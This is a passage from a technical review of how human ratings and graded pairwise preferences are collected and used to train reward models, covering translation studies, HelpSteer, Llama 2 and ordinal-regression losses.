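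| Trained on the ratings directly | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| Trained on shuffled ratings | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| Trained with a reward model | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The shoppers' ratings were no more useful than shuffled ones, while automatic scores produced clear gains. This is good evidence that the problem was the ratings rather than the training methods.

The reward model could hardly predict the shoppers' ratings (a correlation of 0.12, against 0.88 for automatic scores), and training on its predictions led to over-optimisation. The predicted rating rose, but BLEU stayed the same and the translations needed more editing, because the reward model greatly overrated some translations with major faults.

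Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Three other experts looked at 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with only 42% of them, mostly the high ones. Shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.7. Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that shoppers were sometimes rating the product, its picture or their purchase.

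More ratings would not fix that problem, since they average out only random errors like those in Nguyen and colleagues' simulation.

Product titles are also hard to judge, since most are strings of keywords. Even the experts who rated them agreed poorly with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.12. (This measure also corrects for chance, but it treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5, so the figure isn't comparable with the students' alphas.)

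Training the program to imitate the translated titles, without using their ratings, raised BLEU to 34.5. Using only the five-star titles gave 34.4, and using a random selection of the same size gave 34.2. The program benefited from training on product titles, whatever their ratings.

### Learning from searches and mouse movements

Feedback inferred from shoppers' behavior was more useful than feedback they were asked to give. A shopper looking for a bicycle lock on eBay might search for "candado bicicleta" and then click on a product whose translated title used "cerradura", another Spanish word for lock. The search shows which word the shopper would have used. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 such clicks and rewarded the translation program for each word in a title that matched the search.

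After this training, the program's titles contained 68% of the words in the shoppers' searches, compared with 63% when it imitated the same titles without the reward. BLEU rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The program therefore mainly learned the shoppers' vocabulary from the searches, and most of the improvement in general quality again came from imitation.

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tried a similar idea with chatbots. They recorded where people pointed the mouse and looked while reading two answers side by side. Predictions of which answer people preferred were right about 55% of the time using the text alone and 64% with the recordings. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features using all the data, including the answers they later tested on.

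### Ratings and preferences for language models

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) later compared the two kinds of feedback on chatbot answers. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. When converted into a preference or a tie, the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons on 58% of 500 pairs, mostly close ones. Choosing evenly at random among the three options (either answer or a tie) would have led to disagreement on 67%.

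Part of this is ordinary disagreement, since people matched the majority on only 63% of comparisons even when everyone used the same format. But Bansal and colleagues also found cases where people gave the answer with more content a higher rating and then preferred the more accurate one in a direct comparison.

Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which system looked best. The researchers trained one reward model on an AI system's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of several answers. The comparison-based system did clearly better when people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, but the two systems did about equally well when people rated the answers. An evaluation may therefore favour systems trained on feedback in the same format.

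Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, found much closer agreement. Their annotators saw two answers together, rated each on a five-point scale and then said which was better and by how much. The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. Making both judgements in one sitting, with the same two answers in view, probably made them more consistent.

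The best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0% on a standard test of whether a model ranks the better answer first, and the best one trained only on preferences scored 92.7%. A preference model that first learned from the ratings reached 93.7%. This contradicts the translation study, where ratings were clearly easier to learn from, and suggests the difference there came from the small amount of data or how the models used it.

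Wang and colleagues also report that annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with equal ratings, which they see as a sign that preferences capture finer differences than ratings. That figure may be too high because annotators had to pick a winner, and the researchers kept only the three most similar of the three to five answers for each pair. Even if five people chose at random between two "slightly better" options, at least three would always pick the same one.

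*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tests ratings of items of similar quality more directly, using professional translators. The same three people judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and simply said which of the two was better.

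| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Alpha, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

Simply choosing the better of two translations produced hardly more agreement than judging them one at a time, much as in the 2018 study. Marking errors side by side increased agreement more, especially for German. When both translations contained the same mistake, translators who saw them separately often marked it in only one. Some apparent differences in quality therefore came from oversights, which may explain why there were so few ties. The one-at-a-time judgements were made a year before the others, so the translators' habits may also have changed.

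Comparisons are not very stable over time either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance, and the 59% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from random choices.

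One advantage of ratings is that they show the size of a difference, which plain choices don't. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that choices alone can't always identify the better of two language models. For example, if one model is better on a medical question and the other on a question of style, the choices are the same whichever difference matters more.

To fix this, they keep the comparison but ask annotators how much money the improvement would be worth. This took only 6 to 10% longer. In a small test where annotators could also judge two models as a whole, training on these amounts favoured their preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. People can thus say how large a difference is without rating each answer in isolation.

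AI systems now often judge text in place of people, and they also do better when they see two answers together. *MENLO* (2025) reports that language models scored answers more accurately when they scored two side by side. In *Elo-Evolve* (2026), the scores a model gave to answers one at a time were about 4.5 times as noisy as its comparisons. However, *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that a confident or wordy style influenced models more when they compared two answers than when they scored one at a time. Models comparing answers also tended not to declare a tie between equally good ones.

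## Graded comparisons collected for language models

Companies that train chatbots have collected far more graded comparisons than any study of robots or translations. These collections show how often annotators see only a slight difference between two responses, and how much they agree in those cases. They can't show directly how often annotators are wrong, because nobody knows the true reward for a chatbot's response.

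### Recording the strength of a preference

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. An annotator wrote a request, read two responses from different versions of the chatbot and had to choose one. The annotator then marked the choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The last level is close to a tie, but the annotator still had to pick a winner, and Meta trained on these pairs along with the rest. To evaluate the finished chatbot, Meta used a seven-level scale with "about the same" in the middle.

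Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs rated at the weakest level rose sharply and the share at the strongest level fell. Meta attributes this to its chatbots improving, which made their responses harder to tell apart, as happens with robots late in training.

Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 are, according to Lambert, the largest recent sets of human preferences released for language models. Annotators can call either response "slightly better", "better" or "much better", or reject both as invalid, but they cannot record a tie. Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2, wanted to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences.

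Wang and colleagues reintroduced ties when they combined the answers. Three to five people judged most pairs, with answers coded from −3 (first response much better) to 3 (second much better). The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded to a whole number, which could be 0, a tie. They dropped the 10% of pairs in which even these three answers were more than two points apart.

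Of the remaining pairs, 22% had an average of 0. Annotators cannot answer 0, and the three answers for each pair lie within two points of each other, so nearly all these zeros must be two-to-one splits between −1 and 1. Another 33% averaged "slightly better" for one response, so in more than half of these pairs annotators on average saw a slight difference or none.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used the same scale for 40,476 pairs, with more than 6,400 annotators. The strength of the answers varied between parts of the collection:

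| | Contractor | Source of requests | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| HelpSteer3, general and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near "better" |
| HelpSteer3, code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near "better" |
| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that one contractor trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the ShareGPT requests were easier and produced more similar responses. Neither explanation is enough alone, because HelpSteer2 and the code part of HelpSteer3 have the same contractor and source but different results. Whatever the cause, "better" may not represent the same difference in quality throughout the data.

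### Agreement before and after filtering

Nvidia measures agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which works much like Krippendorff's alpha. For HelpSteer2, kappa was 0.49 before filtering. It rose to 0.84 after Nvidia kept the three most similar answers and dropped the pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.88 after it also removed the zeros. For HelpSteer3, kappa was 0.89 after filtering.

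The filtered figures are weak evidence about the annotators, because the three most similar of five answers agree well even if people choose at random. With random choices, every pair would pass the filter, and kappa would be almost 0.9.

If each pair had only three annotators and they answered at random, the filter would drop 72% of pairs. It dropped 10%, so the annotators were not guessing. The unfiltered value of 0.49 is still the better measure of their precision. It means that roughly half the variance in the answers came from differences between the pairs, and the rest from noise and differences between annotators.

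Much of the disagreement about which response is better occurs where the preference is weakest. In about two in five of the HelpSteer2 pairs that averaged either 0 or "slightly better", some annotators preferred one response and some the other, even after the filter had removed the least similar ratings.

Meta's reward model was least accurate on pairs where annotators saw little difference or were unsure. On new pairs compared for helpfulness, it picked the annotator's choice 81% of the time when the annotator had marked it "significantly better", 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% for "negligibly better / unsure". Meta reports that annotators also agreed with each other more when the responses were clearly different.

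### Current handling of near-equal responses

Developers often leave out near-equal pairs. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train language models, quotes the rule for Anthropic's 2022 collection, which excludes ties and comparisons at the weakest level and counts all others equally. This may be why later searches of that collection using language models found so few ties. Nvidia publishes the pairs that average 0 but does not use them to train its reward models.

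The practice continues in 2026. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* let annotators answer "about the same", but tested models only on pairs in which one response was rated "much better", because people too often changed their minds about slight preferences. According to Lambert, most developers still reduce graded comparisons to a winner and a loser, and no way of using the strength of a preference has become standard.

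Leaving out weak preferences makes the remaining labels more reliable, but under the Rao-Kupper model of ties, it also leads the reward model to overestimate small differences.

Other researchers have looked for better measures of preference strength than the annotator's own label. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with preferences labeled "clear" or "slight". With agreement between annotators as the measure of strength, it matched the accuracy of ordinary Bradley-Terry training using about 30% fewer pairs. Response time did not work as a measure, possibly because annotators were also answering other questions about each pair.

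*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses judgements of which of two preferences is stronger, instead of rating each preference's strength on a scale with fixed levels. People usually find comparisons easier than ratings, but a language model (GPT-4.1) made the judgements in at least one of the paper's experiments. It is still unclear how consistently people could make these comparisons.

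### Margins, weights and soft labels

Developers have tried three simple ways of putting the levels into the loss. Write d for the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one, and σ(x) for 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The plain Bradley-Terry loss is −ln σ(d). The three alternatives are

margin: loss = −ln σ(d − m)

weight: loss = −w ln σ(d)

soft label: loss = −[ p ln σ(d) + (1 − p) ln σ(−d) ]

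Meta used margins and tried two sets of values for m. From the strongest level to the weakest, the values were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in one set and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the other. Wang and colleagues introduced the weights for HelpSteer2, with w equal to 3, 2 or 1. Soft labels come from a 2024 paper by Gunter and colleagues, and typical values of p are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two rewards apart when the predicted difference is 1, using Meta's larger set of margins. The plain loss gives 0.27 at every level.

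| | Strongest level | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Weight | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.27 | – |
| Soft label | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.08 |

Training with a margin or a weight always pushes the two rewards further apart, though the push weakens as the difference between them grows. A soft label, like a smoothed one, pushes them apart only until the difference reaches a fixed value, here 2.9 for the strongest level and 0.6 for the weakest. The difference in the table is above 0.6, so the weakest soft label pulls the two rewards together.

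Weights also change what the reward model learns when annotators disagree. Suppose one annotator in four finds response A much better and the other three find B slightly better. Under the unweighted loss, the model learns that B has a 75% chance of being preferred. If "much better" has a weight of 3 and "slightly better" a weight of 1, the two sides have equal total weight, and the model learns that A and B are equally good. In HelpSteer2 each pair has one averaged label, so weights can have this effect only across similar pairs.

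m, w and p are guesses, although repeated judgements could provide evidence for p. If each answer matches a person's stable preference with probability q, and errors are independent, the person picks the same winner twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeat rates of 59% for slight preferences and 74% for strong ones, which would make q very roughly 0.71 and 0.85. Both are somewhat below the usual soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95.

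The gains from using the levels have been small. Meta's reward model was right on 62.5% of new pairs without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins raised accuracy most at the strongest level, from 79.1% to 80.7%, and slightly lowered it at the weakest. They also pushed rewards towards the extremes, and Meta warns that this can affect reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that the developers of Llama 3 later dropped the margin because it brought diminishing improvements.

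On HelpSteer2, weights worked better than margins for training reward models. Models trained from scratch scored 91.5% on the RewardBench test collection with either the plain loss or margins, and 92.7% with weights. When Wang and colleagues trained language models directly with DPO, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The three versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on one standard test of chatbots, each with an uncertainty of almost three points.

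### Learning the thresholds between levels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues replace these hand-picked numbers with ordinal regression. Their model extends Rao and Kupper's from three outcomes (win, tie and loss) to any number of levels. Each level covers a range of impressions, and the fitting procedure learns the thresholds between the ranges together with the rewards.

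A scale from −3 to 3 has seven levels and therefore six thresholds. Write s for the reward of the first response minus the reward of the second, and let positive levels favour the first. The probability of a level whose range runs from a to b is

P(level) = σ(b − s) − σ(a − s)

where the bottom range starts at minus infinity and the top range ends at plus infinity. The loss is −ln P(level) for the level the annotator reported.

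Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and the reward model scores the first response 1 point higher than the second. "Slightly better" covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5, so its probability is σ(0.5) − σ(−0.5) = 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The probabilities of all seven ratings are as follows.

| Level | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2% | 6% | 11% | 20% | 24% | 26% | 12% |

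A lead of 1 falls in the range for "slightly better", but "better" is a little more probable because its range is wider. Picking the range that contains s and picking the most probable level therefore give different answers in this example, although Afsharrad and colleagues describe them as equivalent.

If the annotator reports "slightly better", the loss is lowest when the preferred response's reward leads by 1, the midpoint of that level's range. If the lead is larger, fitting reduces it. Only the top and bottom levels push the rewards apart without limit. A level of 0 keeps the rewards close, so near-equal pairs are useful training data. Afsharrad and colleagues seem to have kept these pairs, because their training and test sets total 9,125 examples, the size of HelpSteer2 with the zeros included.

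In these experiments, symmetric thresholds, where the threshold for −2, for example, mirrors the one for 2, usually worked better than separate thresholds for the two directions. This is to be expected, since it is arbitrary which response comes first. Calling A much better than B is the same judgement as calling B much worse than A, so any real asymmetry would have to come from the order in which annotators see the responses.

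### Why the thresholds need a penalty

If every training pair already falls in the range for its label, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 keeps each pair in its range and raises the probability of its label. In the example, the probability of "slightly better" rises from 24% to 46% when everything is doubled, and to 99% when everything is multiplied by ten. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the multiplier grows, so no finite solution is best.

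Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, the thresholds and rewards grew throughout training. Both settled when λ was 0.1 or 1. Values below 0.1 made training unstable, and values above 10 constrained the thresholds too much.

The proof assumes that one set of rewards can satisfy every label. This is impossible in principle when annotators contradict each other, and the loss from pairs outside their range increases as the scale grows. Disagreement can therefore limit the scale, just as it indicates the size of reward differences in the Bradley-Terry model. But a large network can memorise many of the contradictory labels, which would explain why the scale also grew in practice. The final size of the rewards thus depends partly on λ as well as on annotators' judgements.

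### Results of ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models on each HelpSteer collection and tested them on RewardBench and the harder RM-Bench, for a total of twelve settings. The table gives each method's average accuracy over all twelve and the number of settings in which it came first.

| | Average accuracy | Settings won |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 |
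| Weight | 69.4% | 2 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric thresholds | 71.1% | 7 |
| Ordinal regression, separate thresholds | 67.6% | 0 |
| All-threshold loss | 68.0% | 1 |

The all-threshold loss adds a penalty for every threshold that lies on the wrong side of the predicted difference. Symmetric ordinal regression performs best on average, but a simpler method was best in four settings. The published runs use a single random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

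In a separate comparison, one language model trained on HelpSteer2 misranked 282 RewardBench pairs with symmetric ordinal regression and 433 with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Afsharrad and colleagues also measured how much more reward the worse response received in each error. The average fell 87%, from 3.83 with Bradley-Terry to 0.50 with ordinal regression, which they interpret as a sign that the remaining errors are mostly close calls.

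The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but the drop in their size may mostly reflect a difference in scale. The penalty on thresholds keeps rewards small in ordinal regression, while the plain loss has no such limit. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would give the same average error of 0.50 without changing any rankings. The largest errors, about 20 for the plain model and 2.5 for ordinal regression, differ by a factor of 8, almost the same as the averages. Comparing the size of each model's errors with its reward differences on pairs it ranks correctly would show whether scale explains the drop.

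Ordinal regression can also predict the preference level. On HelpSteer3 validation data, it predicted the exact level for about 55% of pairs and came within one level for 85%. On the 448 HelpSteer2 test pairs, the figures were only 29.7% and 72.5%. These are different datasets, so the gap between them does not measure overfitting. Within HelpSteer2, however, the share of exact predictions was 60.2% on training pairs, compared with 29.7% on test pairs.

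For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained models with margins, weights or soft labels, then fitted thresholds to the models' rewards. These models predicted the exact level in 11 to 16% of the test pairs. The researchers conclude that the thresholds have to be learned together with the rewards. However, about 21% of the test pairs appear to have level 0, so always guessing 0 would have beaten all three models. The fitted thresholds must have transferred poorly to the test pairs, so the results are weak evidence of how well fitting thresholds after training could work.

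### Shifted and random labels

To test robustness, Afsharrad and colleagues changed some of the HelpSteer2 labels before training. In one version they moved these labels one level up or down at random, and in the other they replaced them with random levels. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels changed | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved by one level | 84.3% | 82.8% | 82.9% | 80.8% | 84.6% |
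| Replaced at random | 84.3% | 80.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no visible harm. A one-level move never reverses a preference, which makes this result less surprising. It changes "slightly better" to either "better" or a tie, and it creates a false winner only when the original label was a tie. Annotators who disagree about a close pair often choose "slightly better" in opposite directions, which are two levels apart, so the simulated errors are milder than a common human one.

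These moves go up or down at random, so they are noise rather than drift, although Afsharrad and colleagues call them systematic. The test does not cover an annotator who gradually starts to call every slight difference "better", or two contractors who use the levels differently. One set of thresholds cannot fit both contractors. Separate thresholds for each contractor or annotator might fit, but estimating them would require enough answers from each.

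Random replacement lowers accuracy more because it reverses the preference in about three of every seven labels it replaces. When half the labels were random, about 21% of preferences were reversed, and accuracy fell by almost nine points. Even with three quarters of the labels random, the model was right far more often than chance. The experiment included only symmetric ordinal regression, so it does not show whether the simpler losses would have performed as well.

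### Imprecision without a true reward

Without a true reward to check against, an annotator's mistake can't be distinguished from an unusual preference. Repeated judgements show how much of the disagreement is noise, which limits how accurate a reward model can be. The repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that slight preferences match a person's stable opinion 71% of the time. If so, even a perfect model of that person would match only 71% of those answers. Meta's model matched 61% of the "slightly better" answers. Noise in the answers would then explain part of the shortfall from 100%, and the model's errors and differences between annotators would explain the rest. These figures come from different projects, so they only illustrate the calculation. A developer could do it properly by having annotators repeat a sample of their own comparisons.

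The order of the responses may also affect ratings. In HelpSteer2, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of this gap comes from slight preferences (18.5% against 14.8%), which would be expected if order matters most when the responses seem similar in quality. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger language models may have written more of the second responses. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish between these explanations.

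Detecting a mistake that all annotators share, such as giving too much credit to length, requires pairs with a known answer, because neither repeated ratings nor agreement between annotators can reveal it. RM-Bench contains such pairs, made by inserting errors into good responses and having people confirm which version is correct. On these pairs, Wang and colleagues compared a reward model trained on the English and code parts of HelpSteer3 with one trained on the multilingual part. When both responses were short, each model scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the wrong response was longer, accuracy fell to 60% for the model trained on English and code and to 78% for the multilingual one.

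The first model's annotators agreed slightly more (a kappa of about 0.90, against 0.86) and expressed stronger preferences. The two models also learned from different requests and languages, so the annotators may not explain the difference between them. Still, neither the high agreement nor the strong preferences indicated that the first model would so often choose a longer, wrong answer.
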